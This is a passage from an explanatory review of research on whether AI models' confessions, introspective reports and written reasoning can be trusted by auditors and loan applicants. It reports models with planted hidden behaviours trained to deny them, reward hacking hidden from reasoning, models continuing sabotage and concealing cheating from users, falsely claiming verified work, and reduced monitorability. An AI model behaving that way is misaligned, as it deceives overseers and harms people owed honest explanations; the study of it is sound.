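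The test was easier than many real cases because the objective was written in the model's instructions. A tendency that a model picks up in training may not appear in any text it can consult. The model also had to disobey its instructions to confess, and the training made it less obedient in general. When a system instruction conflicted with a user's request, the model followed the system instruction 61% of the time, down from 72% before the training. Li and colleagues doubt that reduced obedience was the main cause of the confessions, but it probably contributed.

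The wording of the question mattered here too. Questions about harm worked less well than questions about hidden objectives, partly because booking expensive flights is undesirable but not obviously harmful. The model admitted to its instructions whether or not it had managed to carry them out, so an admission did not prove that misconduct had occurred. It pursued the hidden objectives as successfully as before.

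### A separate honest persona

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, avoid these side effects by leaving the working model unchanged. They train an adapter, a small set of additional weights that an operator can switch on and off. The model first answers with the adapter off. The operator then switches the adapter on and inserts a prompt, for example one saying that the model's personality has changed and that it should now honestly review what it did. This "honest persona" writes a review that ends in a pass or a fail. Users never see the review, and it can't influence the answer.

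To train the persona, the researchers needed examples of misconduct that were hard to spot but that they could label correctly. They had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, write each task and two sets of instructions for it, one neutral and one that encouraged a particular fault, for example by telling the model not to upset the author of an essay it was reviewing. Claude could compare the two answers and had the instructions that produced each one, so it could identify faults that an outside reader might miss. The method produced 28,321 examples from several models on eleven topics, including flattery, fabricated statistics and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what the developer wanted).

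Dietz and colleagues tested the method on a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B that its developers had trained to exploit invented biases of a reward model, such as one favoring country populations in brackets, and to deny doing so. The results below are the share of answers that each reviewer judged correctly.

| Reviewer | Answers that exploited a preference | Clean answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, without the adapter | 0% | 100% |
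| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, reading the answers | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The persona's miss rate was 3.4% and its false confession rate was 4.7%. The ordinary Llama had never learned the invented preferences but still caught almost half of the cases, which means many answers contained visible clues. The persona caught more, which suggests that it used information that was not in the text. This does not show whether it had access to the model's internal states.

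These are the best results from several versions of the prompt, and the researchers trained each configuration only once. The persona did badly on fabricated statistics unless its training had covered them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model can invent a figure without representing it as false, and so have nothing to confess. In some reviews, the persona described the exploit accurately but argued that it was legitimate and passed the answer.

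Attackers can also manipulate the persona. One automated attacker that targeted it directly needed about four attempts on average to get a harmful answer past its review. Adding the words "I note I am being jailbroken" to the prompt protected a Qwen model against 50 attempts, but similar changes didn't help Google's Gemma.

### AuditBench and introspection adapters

Dietz and colleagues' main test covered one model and one kind of misconduct. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as inventing citations, flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests.

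The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways, training some models on example conversations and others on 40,000 invented documents that described the model as having the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, by using an automated attacker to provoke confessions and another model to rewrite them without the admissions. Half of the models learned only from the rewritten versions, while the other half also learned to avoid the original confessions. These combinations produced 56 models.

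An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 tests each auditing method by questioning each model and making ten guesses about its behaviour. An investigation succeeds if any guess is right. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations. Results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. The average success rate across all methods was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, and nobody knows which group most resembles a model that develops bad behaviour by accident.

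In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues used AuditBench to test an adapter that makes a model describe habits it has learned, rather than review a single answer. They created nearly 600 variants of one base model, each with a known behaviour, such as adding errors when asked to correct spelling. They then trained a single adapter that could be attached to any variant to make it describe its own behaviour. A second round of training favoured accurate descriptions over invented ones.

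An investigator agent that used the adapter succeeded in 59% of investigations. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next best method, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for a method that gives the model many fragments of text to continue. The adapter may therefore be only one percentage point better than a method that does not ask the model to report on itself.

The 59% also depends on the investigator's own work and its ten guesses, so it is not the rate at which models confessed. The adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models. In a separate experiment with two of the AuditBench behaviours, 22% and 26% of responses described the behaviour correctly, up from zero without an adapter.

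Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on the reward-exploiting model that Dietz and colleagues had used. With the adapter, the model revealed 16 of its 52 planted behaviours, compared with two without it. Its output never included the goal behind them, which was to score well with the reward model, so an auditor would not have learned what connected the behaviours.

The choice of training examples affects what a model reports. In one comparison, training on examples that included variants with harmless roles, such as a safety-focused medical expert, reduced the average rate at which models described their planted behaviours from 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that the harmless examples biased the adapter towards describing good behaviour. A company training such an adapter could unintentionally weaken it in this way.

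### Confessions to things that never happened

Introspection adapters also produce many false confessions. When Shenoy and colleagues attached theirs to two models that secretly underperformed, 33.0% of responses reported this kind of behaviour, but so did 15.8% of responses from comparable models that did not underperform. The adapter tended to falsely report behaviours that resembled its training examples, especially when the researchers applied it to the unmodified base model.

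Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found the same weakness. The introspection adapter missed some of their seven planted behaviours entirely and consistently reported wrong ones instead. Their own adapter detected all seven and roughly halved the rate of invented behaviours, but it requires the model's training data, which a company may not want to give an outside auditor.

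Some models make false confessions even without an adapter. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B about behaviours from AuditBench that nobody had planted in it. The model admitted to four of them, including inventing citations and promoting itself, in response to 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two newer Qwen models did so for at most 2.5% of such questions. Llama is the base model for AuditBench and for most of the adapter experiments, so some confessions in those tests might have occurred without planted behaviour.

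A detailed confession can still be unreliable. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a control model with no planted behaviour described specific, sinister goals that involved maximising engagement and collecting data. The wording of the question largely determined the details. An auditor who asks a model about a suspected fault should therefore ask the same question of a comparable model known not to have that fault.

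## Can models observe what they are asked to report?

Researchers can test whether a model observes its own computation by using a single model, rather than comparing a faulty model with a sound one. They change something in the model's computation and ask the model about it. They then compare its answers with those it gives after a sham change, in which they follow the same steps but alter nothing. If the answers don't differ over many trials, the model is guessing, even if some of its answers are correct.

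### How a correct report can be a guess

Suppose the lender asks its agent whether it tends to leave documents unread on long tasks, and the agent says yes. That may be true, but plenty of public text describes AI agents skipping work, and the agent may only be repeating it. An agent that opened every file could give the same answer.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives a simpler example. A model can correctly call itself a "transformer-based language model" because it learned the phrase in training, without examining its own design. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, sets four conditions for calling a report introspective:

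- Accuracy: the description is correct.
- Grounding: if the internal state had been different, the description would have been different too.
- Internality: the model did not work out the answer by reading its own earlier output.
- Metacognitive representation: the model registers the fact about its state before putting it into words. A model that says "love" only because someone has made that word more likely does not meet this condition.

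Lindsey's experiments test the fourth condition only indirectly. The first two matter most to an auditor, because an ungrounded report stays the same when the facts change.

### Eight models that could not tell

While a language model processes text, each of its layers computes many numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. A researcher who has the model's weights can change these numbers during a run without changing the input text. The researcher then knows something about the model's internal state and can check the model's report against it.

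In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) ran this kind of test on eight open-weight models with 0.5 to 15 billion weights. Ferrara gave each model a question from a standard benchmark, such as a maths problem, altered the model's activations at one layer, and asked it whether its computation had changed. Sham runs repeated the procedure without the alteration. Other runs used a random disturbance, or showed an untouched copy of the model only the visible text.

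Sham runs are necessary because some models give the same answer whether or not the run was altered. Qwen2.5-7B reported no change in all 94 altered runs and all 96 sham runs that produced a usable answer. Mistral 7B reported a change in 94.9% of altered runs, but also in 89.5% of sham runs.

Ferrara scored the reports with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered run gets a higher "something changed" score than a randomly chosen sham run. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. Over 11,216 pairs of runs, the AUROC was 0.5007, and a statistical test put any advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points. None of the eight models reliably distinguished altered runs from sham runs.

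The activations did contain the answer, since a linear probe (a simple classifier) that Ferrara trained could tell altered activations from unaltered ones. It was right 95.8% of the time for Qwen and 75.0% for Mistral, compared with 50% for guessing. In later layers, closer to the model's output, the probes made no mistakes on the 48 test cases. Ferrara also fine-tuned a copy of Qwen to report such changes. It correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs, even though the alterations had not appeared in its training. The test could therefore detect a model that reports correctly, and Ferrara concludes that the failure occurs between the internal state and the words.

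The evidence is much stronger for some of these models than for others. All 11,216 pairs come from Qwen and Mistral, the only two models that Ferrara probed. The comparison of all eight models had just 508 usable pairs, partly because some models rarely produced an answer the software could read. The probes also had an advantage because they were trained on 144 labelled examples, while the models were given none.

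A probe can also pick up traces that a model has never learned to use. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered the activations for one of nine sentences and trained a probe to find which one. Even in an untrained network, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, against about 11% for guessing. A successful probe shows that the activations carry a trace of the change, but the model may be unable to report it.

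Qwen's stated confidence was a useful signal, averaging 0.62 after an alteration and 0.86 after a sham. Confidence alone gave an AUROC of 0.647. Qwen's yes-or-no answer never varied, so an auditor who recorded only that answer would have missed the difference.

### When models do detect a change

Rubin and colleagues also asked the model itself which sentence they had altered. OLMo 3 32B, an open model, answered correctly 89.6% of the time when they made the change at the first layer, but only 37.7% when they made a change of the same size at layer 6. They chose the better setting after trying many, so 89.6% is close to a best case. The result still shows that a failure at one layer, like most of those in Ferrara's study, does not establish a general inability to detect changes.

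The best-known positive result comes from Lindsey's experiments on Anthropic's Claude models. To inject a concept such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the model's activations on a prompt about dust, subtracted the average activations for other words, and added the difference to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. In that conversation, Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one. An answer counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly.

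Claude Opus 4.1 detected injected concepts in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. It never claimed an injection in 100 trials without one, so its successes were not lucky guesses. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model wrote that it detected nothing, and then that the ocean remained calm.

The result depended heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of 50 answers suggested that the model had detected the concept. Auditors looking for a problem they could not describe in advance would usually have to ask an open question like this one.

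In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two very large open models. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 53.9% of its coherent answers and Llama 3.1 405B in up to 31.7%. Neither model reported one in the control trials. The models named the right concept far less often, at most 13.9% of the time for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". The models apparently detected that something was unusual and then guessed a common word.

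Even the detections need some discounting, because injections evidently make some false claims more likely. At one of the settings that worked well, Qwen also answered yes 16.3% of the time when Lederman and Mahowald asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It still answered yes more often to the real question, so the effect did not disappear.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested whether models detect changes to their activations or just anything strange. In a third kind of trial, the researchers left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often labelled these trials as injections too. When "the text was manipulated" was offered as a separate answer, Llama performed close to chance.

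In some experiments, models predicted labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. A re-examination found that simple classifiers that saw only the input words did as well as the models, so those tests gave no evidence that the models had access to their internal states.

Singh and colleagues add a stricter requirement, similar to Lindsey's fourth condition. They argue that a program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number crossed a threshold could be accurate without monitoring itself in any meaningful sense. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) defends a more generous reading. Its experiments changed hidden activations while keeping the visible text fixed, and they support a causal link from the change to the report. An auditor doesn't need to settle this dispute, because a reliable warning is useful however the model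 produces it. The confusion between altered text and altered activations does matter in practice, because a model that reports interference may not be able to tell an auditor whether it came from a user's message or from someone tampering with the model.

Some models may detect more than they report. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion weights almost always denied that concepts had been injected into its activations, although its middle layers showed clear signs of detecting them. These signs weakened towards the output. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Training models to deny having inner states could produce this pattern.

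### A state that changed behaviour and went unreported

Most of these experiments injected harmless words. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) later injected a pattern that affects what models do. Other researchers had found a "pain direction", a pattern of activations that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other bad experiences. The name does not imply that the model feels anything.

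With this pattern active, Qwen2.5-32B chose to delete a user's photographs rather than turn on a desk lamp in 80% to 83% of trials. With a sadness pattern of the same strength, it did so in 16% to 29%. A probe could tell the two states apart with 98% to 100% accuracy.

The models almost never reported the injected pain pattern. Ferrara added the pattern while models worked on neutral tasks, then asked what had changed and offered pain as one of five answers. Qwen2.5-32B never chose pain in 2,880 trials with injected patterns. Ferrara also tested three smaller set-ups with three wordings and four strengths, and in 35 of the 36 combinations no model named the injected pain. In the remaining combination, Llama named it in 4 of 120 trials, but it also named pain in 3 of those 120 when it could see only its own altered text.

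Trained denial does not seem to explain this result. One of the models had an adapter that stopped it from replying that an AI has no feelings, and it still did not name the state. Keeping the pattern active while the model answered also made little difference.

Ferrara then trained adapters to report the injected states, and in the smaller models the adapters were right on every task held back from training. But when Ferrara trained them on some states and tested them on others, they reported many of the new states as nothing and misidentified most of the rest as similar states from training. A company could therefore truthfully say that its model reports the states it was trained on, and an auditor would still learn little about the others.

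### Predicting their own behaviour

A tendency, such as skipping documents or giving in to pressure, appears only over many runs. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured models' tendencies in nine behavioural evaluations and asked the models to predict their own results. One evaluation recorded how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each academic subject when the user objected. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never do so in any subject.

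Blandfort and Pawar scored the predictions by correlation, *r*, which is 1 when predicted and actual rates rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Given only a description of the situation, models predicted their own behaviour at *r* = 0.04. Seeing the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. But when models saw the same questions and were asked about "capable AI agents in general", their answers predicted their own behaviour at 0.28. Other models' predictions about themselves matched a model's behaviour even better, at 0.35. The answers therefore appear to describe AI assistants in general and to contain very little about the particular model.

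The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves was that they gave rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower than they gave for AI agents in general. If the lender wants to know how often its agent will skip documents, asking the agent how often such agents skip them would give an equally informative and less flattering answer.

Other studies suggest that models have some ability to introspect. *Looking Inward* (2024) defined introspection as access to facts about oneself that the training data alone cannot supply, and found evidence of it when models predicted their own responses to hypothetical prompts. The models struggled to predict long responses, such as stories. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also found that leading models have privileged access to how they will respond, but this ability did not transfer easily between tasks.

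Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the difference arises because a model computes its response to a single prompt in one run, and a report can draw on that computation, whereas no single run represents how often it behaves a certain way across many situations. They also fine-tuned four models on records of each model's own behaviour. This improved predictions on the kind of test used in training, but it also changed the behaviour, so each model partly described how it used to behave.

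Reports of planted tendencies can be unreliable too. *Did you lie?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, put 22 yes-or-no questions to Llama 3.3 70B and to the version of it that other researchers had trained to exploit a reward model's biases. The correct answer for the trained version was yes on eleven of the questions, but it answered no to eight of those. It answered yes when asked if it had a "hidden objective" and no when asked if it had a "secret objective". It then answered yes when asked if it had a secret objective to take over the world, although it had no such objective.

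Both the trained and the ordinary Llama answered that they had a hidden objective, so the trained version's correct answer was uninformative. Of the eleven true statements, the trained version answered yes and the ordinary one no to only one, and the reverse happened for two. The trained version had learned to deny its behaviour, so some of its wrong answers may be concealment, but that cannot explain the ordinary Llama's false admissions.

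### How accurate reports emerge in training

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, studied preferences that a model could not have guessed. They invented 100 characters and gave each one random likes and dislikes. One was Gregor Samsa, who had to choose between washing machines that differed in noise, price and three other features. The character's score for a machine was a weighted sum:

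*U* = *p*₁*x*₁ + *p*₂*x*₂ + … + *p*₅*x*₅

Here each *x* is a feature of the machine, scaled from 0 to 1, and each *p* is a weight between −100 and 100. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B to pick the option with the higher score, without showing it the weights. In separate conversations, they asked it to state the weights it used. They compared the stated weights with those implied by its choices.

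After 1,000 training steps, the weights implied by the model's choices correlated with the true weights at 0.82, but its stated weights correlated with its choices at only 0.25. By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. The model learned to report accurately long after it learned to choose well, although nobody had trained it to report. Smaller versions of Qwen3 learned to choose about as well but never learned to report accurately under the same training.

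The researchers traced the change to where the model stored the preferences. The version that reported accurately stored them five or six layers earlier. This might let the later layers, which turn information into words, use them. When the researchers trained only the first 10 to 20 layers of a 14-billion-parameter model, it too reported much more accurately.

They then looked for an internal difference between models that report accurately and models that don't. They made 32 pairs of models that chose equally well, where one model in each pair reported its preferences accurately and the other did not. For each model, they estimated how much every part of its adapter contributed to the choices and to the reports, then calculated how similar the two patterns were, with 1 for identical and 0 for unrelated. The similarity averaged 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones. They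 also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. Accurate reporters needed far fewer parts to regain their performance, which supports the idea that their choices and reports share a cause.

An auditor could calculate this similarity without understanding the report. But the scores of the two groups overlap, so the method can't establish whether an individual model's report is accurate, and Atkinson and colleagues warn that a low score is weak evidence of an inaccurate report. In the main comparison, every accurate model was also built on the version with more training, so the extra training may explain part of the difference. The preferences were simple sums of five features, and nobody has shown that the signature exists for something like a habit of skipping documents.

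Other methods that use a model's activations to judge its reports have also worked less well outside the conditions they were developed in. The AI Security Institute tested detectors that look for lies in a model's activations or word probabilities. They were typically 81% to 85% accurate when a prompt told the model to lie, but 50% to 65% accurate when the model had been trained to lie. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

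### Actions that the model can read back

An agent doesn't need access to its activations to report which files it opened. The record of its actions is usually part of the text it is processing, unless the software has condensed or deleted it. A report based on this text is not introspection under Lindsey's third condition. Relying on the text is an advantage for an audit because someone else can read the same record.

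It is harder to tell from a record whether the agent meant to do something. Lindsey tested whether a model could report its intentions by inserting an out-of-place word, "bread", as if the model had written it, and then asking whether the model had meant to say it. Claude Opus 4.1 called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations from before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as its own and said it was intentional. Its answer therefore drew partly on its earlier internal state, and anyone able to alter that state could make it claim an intention it never had.

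### Whether reliability falls from actions to internal states

The results only partly fit an order that would be convenient for regulators, in which models report actions best, tendencies less well and internal states worst.

| What the model reports | Without training to report it | After training to report it |
|---|---|---|
| An action visible in its own text | GPT-5.6 Sol clearly explained its cheating in 18% of cases | Nearly 100% accurate confessions in OpenAI's word-count task |
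| A learned tendency | Blandfort and Pawar: *r* = 0.04 for general behaviour. Atkinson and colleagues: *r* = 0.83 for preferences, after long training on choices | An introspection adapter described the planted behaviour at least once in 50 of 56 models, with many false confessions elsewhere |
| An injected internal state | Ferrara: chance in eight models. Lindsey: about 20% in Claude Opus 4.1 | Ferrara: 100 of 100, for one kind of alteration |

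Models are better placed to report their actions than their tendencies or internal states, though the 18% figure doesn't show this. The agents that cheated usually had the relevant information but often left it out of the report, which better training or a more specific question can correct. Models often don't have access to the information they would need to report their tendencies and internal states.

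Models are not clearly better at reporting their tendencies than their internal states, or the reverse. A correlation of 0.04 and an AUROC of 0.5007 are on different scales and can't be ranked against each other, but both are close to useless. Opus 4.1's detections were rare but more informative than either. Training made a larger difference than what the models were asked to report, though it usually helped only with what it covered.

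### How far the results apply to frontier models

Ferrara states that the August study, which tested models with up to 15 billion weights, does not estimate what the most capable ("frontier") models can report. Several findings suggest that its results would underestimate what these models can report. Models with 235 and 405 billion weights detected injections in Lederman and Mahowald's tests, and Lindsey's two most capable models performed best. Among Lindsey's other models, however, the more capable ones were not reliably better at detecting injections.

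Size is also a poor guide to capability. Llama 3.3 70B, which made so many of the false confessions, ranks below a recent Qwen model with 2 billion weights on one index of general capability. On a set of eleven questions about deliberate underperformance, Llama falsely confessed three times, while Google's Gemma 3 27B and two open OpenAI models never did, although a model that answers no to everything would also make no false confessions. Newer models should be tested before they are assumed to be as unreliable as Llama.

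There is more direct evidence that the finding about tendencies holds for frontier models. Blandfort and Pawar tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and found that their self-reports were not detectably better than those of smaller models. The estimated gain in correlation was 0.02, with a margin of error ranging from a loss of 0.12 to a gain of 0.17. The frontier models were, however, better at predicting how AI assistants behave in general.

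An injected state may differ from one that arises during ordinary work. Lindsey and Ferrara both caution that their methods put models in an artificial situation. A model might fail to report an injected pattern because nothing in training resembled it, yet report a familiar state such as uncertainty well. A strong injection may also be easier to detect than the slight shift that leads an agent to stop reading after three documents.

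Evidence about the internal states of closed models comes mainly from their developers. Singh and colleagues used open models because nobody outside Anthropic had the access needed to repeat Lindsey's experiment on Claude. The 20% figure is therefore a company's own report about its model's self-reports. The European Commission's evaluators could use their powers of access to run the experiment themselves, including the sham trials.

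## Does a model's account of its reasoning count as an explanation?

A rejected loan applicant cannot run experiments on the lender's model and can only ask for an explanation. A language model can write a fluent one in seconds, but whether the lender may rely on it depends on what the law requires an explanation to do.

### What the EU's Court of Justice requires

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer's credit as too weak. The customer wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result, and the dispute went to the Court of Justice of the European Union. According to the court's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an explanation "must enable the data subject to understand and challenge the automated decision".

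According to heise online's *ECJ*, a company must tell people what procedure and principles it actually applied and let them understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is neither necessary nor sufficient, since most people could not find a mistake in a formula. The Court suggested that a company might instead explain how much different personal data would have changed the result.

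If the company claims the details are trade secrets, it must disclose them to a court or supervisory authority for assessment, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's briefing *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025). The Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) also lists verifying the accuracy of the information among its subjects, so someone may check whether an explanation is accurate.

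Suppose the lender's agent again opens only three of an applicant's fourteen income documents, but this time one of the three is a payslip from a month of unpaid leave. The agent reports that it has checked all fourteen and that the applicant earns less than the application states. The loan officer refuses the loan. When the applicant asks why, the lender forwards the agent's account.

The account is clear, and low income is a common reason to refuse a loan. But the applicant would conclude that the lender had read the tax return, which shows a normal year's income, and found it unconvincing. They might argue about how much weight a tax return deserves, or give up. Their best objection is that nobody read the tax return, but the account gives them no reason to raise it.

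The account describes a procedure that the lender did not apply, whether the applicant relies on data protection law or on Article 86 of the AI Act.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it names the factors that produced the output. "Your income was too low" is a plausible explanation for almost any refused loan. If the model refused the loan because of the applicant's foreign address, a faithful explanation would name the address, which would probably embarrass the lender.

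Language models write plausible explanations easily because their training text contains many reasons people have given for decisions. A model can write one for a refused loan using only the application form and the outcome. It can also list several true factors and leave out the decisive one.

An applicant needs a faithful account even when it reflects badly on the lender, because a bad reason is what they would want to challenge. The introspection experiments altered a model's activations, but researchers can also test faithfulness by changing the input and checking whether the model's account matches the effect on its answer.

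### The hint test

The standard test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the model acknowledges the hint in its reasoning.

The faithfulness score is the share of switched answers for which it does so:

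*F* = acknowledged switches / all switches

If a hint changes 200 answers out of 1,000 and the model mentions the hint in 120 of those, *F* is 60%. The other 800 cases don't count because the hint didn't visibly change the answer. Models also change some answers by chance, so a careful tester repeats the questions without the hint to see how often that happens.

In 2023, Turpin, Michael and colleagues showed that biased prompts could distort a model's reasoning with no mention of the bias in its explanation. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length by adding hints about the answers to their prompts. When one of these models, DeepSeek R1, used a hint, the hint was mentioned in its written reasoning 39% of the time.

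*Lie to Me* (2026), a study of open-weight reasoning models, reports higher faithfulness scores than Chen and colleagues did, but the scores depend heavily on the scoring method. Overall faithfulness was 69.7% when a Claude Sonnet model judged the reasoning, and 82.6% under a method that combined keyword matching with a locally run model. For hints that invited the model to agree with a user, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. They ranked the models in much the same order, so the test is more useful for comparing models than for measuring how faithful any one of them is. Because the two studies used different questions, hints and judges, the higher scores don't prove that models have improved.

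Judges can reasonably disagree because a model may mention a hint and deny that it mattered. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test in which a patient suggests a diagnosis. The older GPT-5.5 often mentioned the suggestion in its reasoning but then presented its conclusion as if it followed from the clinical evidence alone. GPT-5.6 Sol more often connected the suggestion to its conclusion. But on moral dilemmas where the user suggested an answer, GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely than GPT-5.5 to write that the suggestion had influenced it. A lender therefore can't assume that a model that scores well on one kind of question will explain credit decisions faithfully.

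The lender could run its own hint test by adding a note such as "the branch manager doubts this one" to a set of old applications and looking for decisions that change to refusals. If the agent then explains those refusals by income alone, its explanations are unfaithful in a way that matters to applicants.

### Google's accidental penalty

Developers might try to improve a model's reasoning by penalising the bad parts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts, or reward hacks, to the model's written reasoning as well.

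Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's safety report on the model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and, in line with the 26% increase, 126 at the end. The number it took without mentioning them would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. This example is only a rough guide, because Google did not publish these counts and the 26% refers to features of solutions rather than to confirmed hacks. But someone who judged the model by its vocabulary would have concluded that it had improved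 by 61%, even though its conduct had got worse.

Google also hid the reasoning in a comparable run. There the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. But the evidence comes from one small run that Google analysed afterwards, not from a planned experiment, and the run did not contribute to any production model. Even at the end, the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts.

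Simple arithmetic explains why such a penalty backfires. Take the pass rates from OpenAI's confession example, 10% for honest work and 50% for a trick. Suppose a pass earns one point, and the grader subtracts a penalty *c* whenever the model mentions the trick in its reasoning. The average scores are:

- honest attempt: 0.1
- trick that the model mentions: 0.5 − *c*
- trick that the model doesn't mention: 0.5

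When *c* is above 0.4, honest work scores higher than the open trick, but the silent trick scores higher than honest work at any value of *c*. Training can therefore push the model towards either honest work or the silent trick. Confession training avoids this problem by scoring the admission separately.

Dragan and Popa use the result to illustrate why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Other companies' training has also put pressure on models' reasoning. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the report Anthropic published in August 2026, has a section titled "Exposing the Chain of Thought Reasoning To Grading Pressure Quite a Lot".

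### Rules that reward clean reasoning

A regulator could easily create the same pressure by requiring lenders, who must not discriminate, to show that their models' reasoning rarely mentions nationality. A developer could meet the target by penalising such mentions in training. The model might then stop using nationality, or it might keep using it, or something closely correlated with it such as a foreign address, without saying so. The lender's figures would look equally good in both cases, and an applicant who suffered discrimination would have lost the best evidence of it.

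If a lender's quality team marks down an agent's account of its reasoning whenever the agent admits to leaving documents unread, and the provider trains the agent on those marks, the agent may learn to leave out the admission. The lender would do better to use the log to count unread documents and mark the agent down for those.

A rule that measures conduct avoids much of this problem. A regulator could compare refusal rates for otherwise similar applicants of different nationalities, whatever the models wrote. It would then have no reason to punish a lender whose model mentioned a bad factor, as long as the lender responded to the disclosure. Penalizing such mentions would give lenders a reason to prefer models that disclose less.

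### Summaries that leave out what the reasoning contains

Applicants and loan officers usually see only the message that a model writes for them after its reasoning. That message may omit things the reasoning contains.

The GPT-5.6 Sol system card reports tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had access to the model's full reasoning. In one test, AISI placed the model in the middle of AI safety research that someone had already begun to sabotage. The model actively continued the sabotage in about 1% of runs. In 76% of those runs, it discussed the sabotage in its reasoning but didn't disclose it to the user. When nothing in the task suggested sabotage, AISI found no confirmed cases.

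Concealed cheating appears to be more common. AISI also gave the model machine-learning tasks and told it to aim for impossibly good scores. In its summaries for users, the model "often" played down its cheating or left it out, although it had called it cheating in its reasoning. The card gives no rate. The nearest figure is the 31% reported for undisclosed cheating in the coding tasks of *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*.

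OpenAI found a similar case internally. The model updated a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it had not. But the company's simulation of ordinary ChatGPT conversations predicted that the model would misrepresent its work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5, so such false reports may be getting rarer in everyday use.

The reasoning can also look more honest than the message. In tests with broken tools, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes planned in its reasoning to be open about the failure, but then presented unverified work to the user as finished. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would have missed this. To know whether an applicant received an honest account, a reviewer has to check both the reasoning and the message against the log.

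Sometimes there is no relevant reasoning to read. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers tests in which models had to find hidden text by hacking a simulated system within set rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the cheating rates, including 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol (about 60 of 475 runs). The models often did not mention the cheating in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much reasoning to write for each action, rarely wrote any for the actions that involved cheating.

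AISI then asked the models about their conduct. The models described it as wrong less than half the time, and often presented a forbidden action as allowed. AISI accepts that some models may have misunderstood the rules. Their accounts would then be sincere, but a sincere false account would leave an applicant no better able to challenge the decision than a deliberately false one.

### What OpenAI says about GPT-6 Astra

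OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model released in September 2026, has lower "monitorability" than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a monitor is less able to infer its behaviour from its reasoning. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what it writes there. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's system card, which calls the decrease "substantial".

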